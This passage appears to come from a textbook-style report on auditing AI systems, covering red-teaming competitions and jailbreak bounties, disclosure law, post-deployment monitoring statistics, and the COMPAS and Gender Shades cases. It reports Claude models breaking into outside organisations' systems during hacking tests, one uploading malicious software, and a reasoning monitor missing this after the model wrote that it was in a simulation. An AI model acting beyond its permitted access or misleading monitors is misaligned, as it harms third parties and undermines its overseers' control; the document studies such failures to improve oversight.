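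If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about eight tries for an even chance of succeeding against the weakest model and about 138 against the strongest. That is a big difference for a company choosing a model, but 138 tries isn't much of an obstacle to someone who can send emails automatically.

The ranking also needs some caution because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organisers reduced one source of bias by hiding the models' names. But they switched off extended reasoning in most models and left it on in three, so a buyer who uses the models differently might get a different ranking.

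The most informative result is probably that successes kept rising in proportion to attempts for every model until the competition ended, so the results don't show that participants had found most of the attacks they were able to find. Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That is reasonable for a casual attacker, but a well-funded one could gather the same information and keep trying for months.

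Comparing such competitions requires knowing what each success rate is a percentage of. In the 2025 competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the published overall rate is 12.7% because it is based on user sessions. In the later one, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, or 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging. The tasks and the definition of success also changed between the two competitions, so the similar rates don't show that agents failed to improve.

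CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a US government account of the later competition, argues that tests have to keep changing because attackers adapt to each new defence. Gray Swan now runs new rounds of the competition. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it held four between April and August 2026 and has added a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use.

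### Anthropic's weapons filters

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers show how little a failed search for weaknesses can prove. These filters are meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited testers to attack a prototype by finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, with rewards of up to $15,000 on offer, and nobody succeeded.

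Anthropic then ran a public round with eight questions from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000. The two rounds weren't identical tests, so the second doesn't show that the first group missed something, but it does show that 3,000 hours of failed attempts weren't proof that the approach was secure.

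The definition of a breach mattered too. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks because it believes they pose the greatest risk of real harm. The better definition depends on the attacker. A novice who needs guidance at every step has to get past the filters repeatedly, but a partial jailbreak may be enough for an expert who lacks only one fact. A report could easily give the number of both universal and partial jailbreaks.

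Anthropic later redesigned the filters, which it said had raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse slightly more harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but testers had searched the prototype for longer and also found none.

If testers like these found universal jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, finding none in 1,700 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 570 hours. Ten people working full time could put in 570 hours in less than two weeks. Attackers who are better than the testers might need less time.

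Anthropic and OpenAI both run ongoing bounties for attacks of this kind. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and decides at its sole discretion what qualifies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to five biology questions with a single prompt. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prize.

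If nobody claims a public bounty, that is weak evidence that finding a breach costs more than the reward. An unclaimed private bounty doesn't give outsiders even this weak evidence, because they don't know who tried or for how long.

### When red teaming is theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every AI risk verges on "security theater". All six exercises in their comparison found problems, but none led the developer to cancel a release. Only half resulted in published examples of what went wrong, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Internal testers may be reluctant to recommend stopping a launch, and external testers usually can't stop one.

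The lack of cancelled releases is weaker evidence than it seems, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly drops a product after testing it rarely publishes a report. They also found that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. So their objection is mainly, and rightly, to what companies and governments infer from these exercises.

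*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticizes testers for concentrating too narrowly on technical flaws in the model. In the CV-ranking example, a recruiter who shares a password or accepts every ranking without reading it may be an easier target than the software.

There is also an argument for keeping audits and red teaming separate. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning by Wood and Duggan that people share less about their weaknesses if they think of red teaming as an audit. This seems plausible, since an engineer who expects a public verdict has a reason to steer testers away from the worst code. A company could let its engineers search for weaknesses frankly and in private, and commission a separate search, with a fixed criterion, for outside readers.

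Better reporting would make theatre easier to spot. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions that covers the version tested, the safeguards in place, the attacker, the testers' expertise and incentives, their time and access, what the company withheld and why, and who is responsible for each fix. "Experts have red-teamed our hiring tool" answers none of them. A useful report on the same invented exercise might read:

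> The vendor paid two testers a fixed fee, and they spent 160 hours testing version 3 with the same access as an ordinary applicant. They found two ways to put an unqualified applicant in the top 20. The vendor blocked one, which then failed in all 20 retests. The other still works. Nobody tested CVs in languages other than English.

This reveals nothing that would help a cheat, and the last two sentences are the ones a buyer most needs.

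### Reporting a flaw safely

Many testers don't work for the developer. In software security, people who find a flaw customarily tell the developer promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and then publish them. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw and a reason not to ignore it.

AI models complicate this custom because the same attack may work on several of them. According to CAISI, attacks in the Gray Swan data that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. A tester who tells only one developer may leave the users of other models exposed. Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes.

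The tester also takes a legal risk. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers' terms of service often prohibit what a tester has to do. A developer can close the tester's account or sue. In the United States it could try to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that covers breaking technical protections. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest work.

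They ask developers for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. The second is a technical safe harbour, a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, with an independent appeal for any who are penalised anyway.

One objection is that criminals will say they are researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on conduct, such as whether the person reported the flaw promptly and avoided harming anyone, which a court can examine afterwards. This test works well for the legal promise, so developers have much less excuse for withholding that promise than the technical one. The test is harder to apply to the technical promise, because the developer has to decide whether to block an account before it knows how the person will behave. Longpre and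 colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and take responsibility for them.

In 2024, none of seven leading developers offered researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, but Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

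In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, introduced a voluntary standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne doubts this covers all AI research (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). For example, testing a chatbot for racist answers may not count as security research.

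Johnson also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects members for its own network of testers. Anthropic's policy supports researchers' right to publish but requires them to coordinate the timing with the company.

Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four are now law, including Illinois's SB 315. None of the bills has a safe harbour for researchers who use AI models to test other systems with permission. These researchers differ somewhat from people who test the models themselves, but they face a similar problem, because a developer with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse anything that looks like hacking. Brundage and colleagues recommend that both policymakers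 and developers introduce safe harbours for testers who follow established good practice.

### A compliant system can still be insecure

A vendor asked about security may say that it follows a recognised framework. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined three such frameworks: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the UK data-protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read them line by line, looking for advice that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, and listed 136 concerns.

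Some of the examples are persuasive. The UK toolkit suggests that organisations map where their data goes, but doesn't require it. The NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, so two companies could both follow it while one accepts ten times as much risk as the other.

The statistics are much less reliable. The paper reports, for instance, that 80% of high-risk concerns in the UK toolkit remain unresolved. But its formula only calculates what share of all the concerns the researchers rated as high-risk or worse, and doesn't measure whether anyone has resolved them. The percentages don't match the paper's own counts either:

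| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

One of the paper's tables also swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI, and a later passage gives 56% for NIST.

The method has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Four industry experts checked only some of the findings. The likelihood and severity ratings depended on judgement. The frameworks' writers didn't intend them as full security standards, though the paper argues that many organisations use them that way. Most importantly, the researchers read documents and didn't attack any systems, so 136 is the number of questionable passages, not the number of ways to break in. A direct test would have the same red team attack products from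 companies that follow a framework and companies that don't.

Whatever the number, a framework lists only the precautions its writers thought of, and an attacker can try something else. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool could document its data, train its staff and review its risks every quarter, and an applicant could still reach the top of the ranking by hiding a line of text in their CV. A retailer that receives a compliance certificate should also ask who last tried to break the tool, how long they spent, and which of their attacks still work.

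## Monitoring a system in use

A vendor's next update to a hiring tool can change which attacks still work on it, as well as any other result an auditor has reported. Deployers find out whether earlier results still hold by using post-deployment monitoring, which means checking a system repeatedly or continuously while it is in real use. Monitoring counts as an audit only if someone has stated beforehand what the system must achieve.

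### Why an audit result expires

The simplest reason to keep testing a system in use is that the vendor changes it. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool, for example, might release version 4, or replace the language model inside version 3 without changing the version number. The old tests were then run on a product that nobody uses any more.

A system can also get worse while its software stays the same. Suppose the retailer's tool misreads 1% of typed CVs and 11% of photographed ones, and a tenth of applicants send photographs. The overall rate is

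0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

The retailer then launches a phone app, and the share of photographs doubles to a fifth:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%

The tool now misreads 50% more CVs than it used to, although nobody has changed it. This kind of change is called drift. People also adapt to a system. Applicants learn which words raise their ranking, and recruiters who come to trust the tool may stop reading the CVs it ranks low.

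Finally, people find new uses for a system. A manager might take a tool that the retailer bought for hiring and use it to decide whom to make redundant, which no earlier audit would have examined.

### Designing the monitoring

The retailer first has to choose indicators. Some measure the harm itself, such as the share of CVs that the tool misreads or the gap between men's and women's selection rates. Others are only indirect signs of trouble but take almost no effort to track, such as the share of CVs that arrive as photographs. The retailer gets about 960 applications a week, so it would notice a doubling in that share within a week. The increase would give staff a reason to check those CVs, though it wouldn't prove harm, because the vendor may have improved how the tool reads photographs.

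To measure the harm, the retailer needs to know the true outcomes. For misread CVs, somebody has to compare the tool's reading with the original. Other outcomes become known late or never. Checking the vendor's claim that top-ranked applicants stay longer takes a year for each group of new employees. Nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so a tool that turns away good people can still have a perfect record among those it lets through. The retailer could get around this by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants each month.

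If hospital staff respond to a sepsis alert early enough to prevent sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm in the log and make the system seem less accurate than it is.

One of the retailer's conditions for release was to inspect 300 CVs a month and suspend the rankings if the tool had misread more than 5% of them. A rise in the true error rate from 2% to 3% would trigger a suspension in only about one month in 50, though a rise to 10% would almost always trigger one. To catch a slow decline in accuracy, the retailer also needs a lower threshold that starts an investigation without suspending the rankings.

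The plan should also specify who receives each alarm, how soon they must look at it, what they may switch off without permission, and who stands in when they are away. An auditor can test this by feeding a batch of unreadable CVs into the system and timing the response.

The plan should also list what triggers a new full audit, such as a new underlying model, a new country or type of job, a confirmed alarm, or a fixed date if none of these happens first. A full audit after every minor update would be too expensive. The vendor could instead rerun the system on the same 1,000 CVs after each update and call the auditor back if the results differ by more than an agreed amount.

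### Six things to monitor

In March 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). NIST staff held three workshops with more than 200 people from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories and collected the problems that practitioners had met in each.

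| Category | A question about the CV-ranking tool | A problem that practitioners report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does it still read CVs correctly? | Too few reliable correct answers to compare with, and no settled baselines or alarm levels |
| Operations | Is it available, and do the logs from all its parts arrive? | Logs scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | Do recruiters still read low-ranked CVs? | Users ignore surveys, or only the unhappy ones answer |
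| Security | Is hidden text getting CVs to the top? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Is the latest bias audit less than a year old? | Rules that change and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Do the same people get rejected everywhere? | Incident reports miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

The list can help find what a plan leaves out. A retailer that tracks only misread CVs is monitoring functionality, and could miss a human factor, such as its recruiters no longer checking the tool's work. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them.

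Some problems affect all six categories. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring, and AI incident databases each use their own criteria. Companies may not know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts. Developers can't track or recall a model after publishing its weights. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly, and another asked who could act on any findings.

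The survey records what people said and wrote but doesn't test whether any method works. It also leaves basic questions open, including how often to monitor, when to stop re-evaluating an old model, and how monitoring differs from an audit.

### Slow alarms and false ones

How often to check depends partly on how quickly evidence accumulates. Suppose the retailer's staff check 50 randomly chosen CVs a week, and the phone app has raised the misreading rate from 2% to 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about

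(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / 0.01² ≈ 1,400 CVs

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and the 80%. Checking 1,400 CVs at 50 a week takes 28 weeks. By then the tool has processed about 27,000 applications and misread about 270 more than it would have at the old error rate.

Testing the data more often might seem to help, but it creates another problem. If the rate stays at 2% and the auditor runs an independent test each month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

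1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Over two years it is 71%. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing will probably start ignoring them.

The auditor could divide the 5% risk of a false alarm among the 12 tests, allowing about 0.4% for each. This keeps the risk for the whole year below 5%, but each test is then more likely to miss a real problem, and the auditor has to know in advance how many tests there will be.

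Methods that stay valid under repeated looking, called "anytime-valid", avoid fixing the number of tests. One version works like a bet. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the misreading rate is 3%, at odds that would be fair if it were 2%. Each misread CV multiplies the stake by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

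0.02 × (0.03/0.02) + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1

so the auditor can't expect to win. A gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the auditor raises the alarm at $20, the risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the system's whole life, even if the auditor looks after every CV. If the rate is 3% from the start, the stake reaches $20 after about 1,400 CVs on average.

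This guarantee can delay detection. If the tool works well for a year and then gets worse, the stake will typically have shrunk to less than a cent, and winning it back to $20 would take well over another year. Quality-control engineers have long used a variant that tops the stake back up to $1 whenever it falls below that. This variant gives up the lifetime guarantee, and at 50 CVs a week it will raise a false alarm about once every four years. But the auditor notices a rise to 3% after about 20 weeks and a rise to 6% after about four, whenever the rise starts. For a hiring tool, that seems the better choice.

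These calculations assume that the CVs checked each week are a random sample. If staff choose the CVs that are easiest to read, no formula can correct the result.

### Auditing as continuous monitoring

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating all auditing as this kind of problem. Each requirement, such as a limit on unfairness or harm, becomes a constraint. The auditor continuously estimates the risk that the system is violating it, and someone intervenes when that risk passes an agreed level. In the notation of the hypothesis-testing framework, their auditor treats g(f) as changing from week to week, whereas a one-off audit estimates it once.

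One approach is to use audit results in the next update and count the audit as successful if the updated model then passes. This is sensible because a finding protects people only if someone acts on it. The response also has to be quick, but developers of a live system usually can't retrain the whole model after an alarm, so they may have to start by adding a filter or restricting use.

The proposal is a research agenda, and its statistical tools don't yet solve the hardest part. One technique that Vadlamani and colleagues recommend for fairness needs the audit data to be "exchangeable" with the data used to calibrate the test, which roughly means that shuffling the two sets together would make no difference. This is a weaker requirement than having every case be an independent draw from the same population, but the retailer's phone app still breaks it, because the later CVs include more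 photographs. A deployer who relies on such a guarantee should ask how drift affects it.

They also raise the question of who audits the monitor when it is another AI model. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2026.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic searched records of its own hacking tests for cases where a Claude model had reached the real internet. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic found three cases in which models had broken into outside organisations' systems, and disclosed them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026).

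In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found another set in which the models had also been online. An AI agent had done the original search and missed them. They contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January, about seven months before the company learned of it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken people about 150 working years at two minutes each. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

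Anthropic's first search failed because the company chose what to search based on its beliefs about which tests had internet access, and the incidents had happened because those beliefs were wrong. An auditor should be wary of any search that is limited by the assumption it is meant to test. The missing set was discovered only because an outsider was due to examine the files, which is a good argument for outside review.

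The wider search is much better evidence, but the figure of 481 million is less reassuring than it sounds. Finding the four known incidents again shows little about how many unknown ones the scan would miss. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about these four when it built this scan. It could learn more by hiding invented incidents of various kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the scan catches. The scan also looked only for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model that did something harmful without leaving any.

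Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, and separate filters in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

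The live monitors' success is encouraging, particularly since the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time to intervene. But a monitor that passes a test on past incidents may still fail on the next one. The failure is more informative because it shows the risk of judging harm partly by the model's description of its situation. If that description is wrong, it can mislead the monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive it.

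Coverage can also fail because someone has switched the monitor off. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its weapons filter had been off for eleven months in conversations with people hired to give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access without the filter and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so a reviewer checking the log of flagged messages would have seen nothing wrong.

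A simple count might have exposed this. If the platform handles a million messages in a week and the filter's records show that it checked 900,000, someone needs to account for the other 100,000. An auditor should make this comparison before reading the alarms, and should take the total from a source the monitoring team doesn't control, such as billing records.

### Safer on average, but lost at a road closure

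Driverless cars are among the most closely watched AI systems, and in 2026 they showed how a good average can hide a specific failure. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported the figure in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and also reported that the company was in trouble because several of its cars had driven into a freeway construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

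On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The crash figure is consistent with the restriction. Waymo says the closure incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. Even if one had caused a crash, it would barely have changed an average over 270 million miles, because closures are a tiny part of all driving. Waymo produced the crash figure itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but even if the figure is right, there is still reason to worry about closures.

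Waymo therefore needs at least two kinds of indicator. Crashes per million miles measure how safe the cars are overall. For rare and dangerous situations, the company should count how often the cars meet one and how often they handle it wrongly, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If, hypothetically, the cars met 2,000 closures and entered 20 of them, the failure rate would be 1%, which is alarming when people may be working on the road.

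The response was also proportionate. California took away one use and left the rest, and a week later the cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets. A deployer can plan for this by deciding in advance which of a system's uses it can suspend separately. After the second nationwide pause, whoever approves a return to freeways could ask what evidence ended the first pause and why it wasn't enough.

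People witness mistakes on a freeway, and in this case the witnesses included police officers. But when a hiring tool misreads a CV, the applicant gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant, so the deployer has to look for the error.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act makes monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, and must report serious incidents to the authorities. In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, Mökander, Axente and colleagues argued in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* that it amounted to a Europe-wide system of auditing under another name. They also warned that someone would have to turn the proposal's vague concepts into criteria auditors could verify.

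The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, removed the European Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. It consulted on draft guidance for incident reports in autumn 2025, but the final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* came out in summer 2026.

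The articles on monitoring and incident reports have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, because the Omnibus postponed them. Until then, it is unclear who has to carry out the monitoring and reporting.

The Act's exemption for tools already on the market also covers copies sold later, until the vendor significantly changes the design. Drift isn't a design change, so a tool could get worse for years without its vendor having any duty under the Act to detect the decline. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

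Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The table compares the law's deadlines, as they stood in the bill's engrossed version, with those in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate European deadline for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the table also includes.

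| Event | Report due within |
| --- | --- |
| EU, high-risk system: most serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU, high-risk system: a death | 10 days |
| EU, high-risk system: serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of EU law | 2 days |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models: serious security breach, such as theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Illinois: critical safety incident | 72 hours |
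| Illinois: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

These are maximum times, and a European developer must report sooner if it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Engineers instinctively want to fix a fault at once, so the monitoring plan should require staff to preserve the logs and the faulty version first.

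All these deadlines depend on what the company knows. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred. Under such a rule, Anthropic's 72 hours for the January incident would have started in August. A reporting deadline on its own therefore slightly favours a company that doesn't look for incidents. The EU counters this by also requiring monitoring. Illinois will require large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but only from 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect.

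The definitions also leave a lot out. In the engrossed Illinois bill, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception. None of Anthropic's four incidents would seem to qualify, although models broke into real companies' systems. A developer that wants to learn from near misses will have to record incidents that the law doesn't require it to report.

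### Privacy and cost

If checking a CV takes three minutes, the retailer spends two and a half hours a week on its sample of 50. Checking 500 a week would take 25 hours and reveal the rise to 3% in about three weeks instead of 28. That would prevent about 240 misreadings, including about 48 that would have lost the applicant an interview. If the rate rises this way once a year, each interview saved takes about 24 hours of extra checking. The retailer would probably do better to keep the sample small and add checks on photographed CVs whenever their share jumps.

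Rao and colleagues report that some customers won't pay for monitoring, and that companies under competitive pressure have little reason to offer it unasked. They also cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", for example by using a slightly less capable model because its behaviour is easier to check.

The loss of privacy is harder to calculate. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came largely from its own tests and training. Searching customers' conversations in the same way would expose private information such as medical worries and business plans. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can identify them. Summaries protect people better, but an investigator can't reconstruct a single incident from a summary.

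An auditor checking for bias can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them. The Digital Omnibus lets developers and deployers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. They must restrict access to the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or at the end of its retention period, whichever comes first. A deployer that repeats the check every year may therefore have to collect the data again each time.

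How much a monitor needs to see depends on whether it is estimating an average or looking for the worst cases. The retailer can estimate its misreading rate from 50 CVs a week and leave the rest unread. A chatbot developer worried about one conversation in a million has to screen every conversation with an automatic filter. It can limit the intrusion by having staff read only the flagged conversations and a small random sample of the rest. Without that sample, nobody will know what the filter misses.

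## Holding developers and deployers publicly to account

Monitoring works only if the people who learn of a problem are willing to act on it. When a company ignores or hides a problem, outsiders can investigate the system themselves, usually without the company's help, and publish what they find. They can't order the company to change anything, so their results have to reach someone who can put pressure on it, such as a regulator, a court, a legislator or a big customer.

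### Investigating without permission

Suppose a job seekers' group suspects that the retailer's CV-ranking tool turns away people with career gaps. The group first has to describe the harm in a way the public will recognise. Almost nobody will be interested to hear that "the tool handles discontinuous employment histories poorly", but a newspaper or a legislator might be if the group describes the same fault as "people who took a year off for cancer treatment get fewer interviews".

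The group then collects whatever evidence it can get from outside. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes investigators who use public-records requests, interviews, automated copying of web pages and data that users donate. For a hiring tool, an experiment would be more convincing. The group could send 300 pairs of applications, identical except for a one-year gap in one CV of each pair. Suppose both applicants get an interview in 60 pairs, neither does in 175, only the applicant without the gap does in 45, and only the applicant with the gap does in 20.

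Only the 65 pairs with different outcomes help show whether gaps matter. If gaps made no difference, these pairs would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 20 would happen about 0.3% of the time. This is strong evidence that the retailer's hiring process penalises gaps, but the penalty may come from a recruiter rather than the software. The retailer is responsible either way, but the group should find out which it is before accusing the vendor. Rejections sent at three in the morning, for example, would suggest that the software made the decision.

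Before publishing, the group sends its findings to both companies and gives them time to reply, which is fair to them and may bring a mistake to light. The group then publishes its method and data, with recruiters' names removed. It repeats the test a few months later because companies often respond to bad publicity with a promise, and a second test helps show whether they kept it.

The experiment's invented applications waste recruiters' time. They may also break a website's terms of service, which is one reason testers want legal protection.

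### ProPublica and COMPAS

Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, based its reoffending scores on 137 questions that defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years.

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) report that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were correct for 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants, but that its errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk.

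In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (later renamed equivant) "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It argues that the scores were similarly accurate for both groups and that a higher-risk rating meant the same thing for both.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Here is an invented score with two ratings, for two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
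| Rated high risk | 600 | 300 |
| Rated high risk and reoffended | 360 (60% of 600) | 180 (60% of 300) |
| Rated low risk | 400 | 700 |
| Rated low risk and reoffended | 120 (30% of 400) | 210 (30% of 700) |
| Everyone who reoffended | 480 (48%) | 390 (39%) |
| Everyone who did not reoffend | 520 | 610 |
| **Did not reoffend but rated high risk** | **240 (46% of 520)** | **120 (20% of 610)** |

The score is equally calibrated: each rating corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Yet people in Group A who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as people in Group B who won't reoffend.

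The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. Let p be the base rate, v the share of high-risk people who reoffend, and s the share of reoffenders whom the score rates as high risk. Then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

The false positive rate is 0.48/0.52 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.75 ≈ 0.46 for Group A and 0.39/0.61 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 0.20 for Group B. If v is the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates can match only if s also differs or the score's high-risk ratings are never wrong. To lower Group A's rate to 20% while keeping v at 60%, the score would have to identify only 32% of Group A's reoffenders, compared with 46% of Group B's.

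Vadlamani and colleagues show the same conflict by applying an auditing tool to the COMPAS dispute. The tool's results support each party's claim under that party's own definition of fairness.

Judges have good reason to care about calibration, because otherwise "high risk" would mean different things for different defendants, but a defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. ProPublica's criterion seems better for public accountability, since someone could lose their freedom because of a wrong high-risk rating. But failing that criterion doesn't show that Northpointe built the score badly, because any imperfect score with equal calibration would face the same trade-off. The base rates are also uncertain, since ProPublica counted new arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

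### What others found in ProPublica's data

ProPublica published its data, so other people could check its work. ProPublica conceded in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that four of the 10,985 defendants in one analysis had overlapping time periods, and said that removing them would not change the outcome.

Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reported a larger mistake. ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset, which raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rates hardly changed when this was corrected, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. But the mistake had inflated the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended, which was central to Northpointe's defence. If the surplus reoffenders were spread evenly across the ratings, a share of 60% would fall to about 51%.

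The main finding held up, and readers learned that a high-risk rating was a weaker sign of reoffending than ProPublica's figures had suggested. Nobody could check Northpointe's side as thoroughly, because the company gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which answers caused the disparity.

### Gender Shades and the second test

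Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

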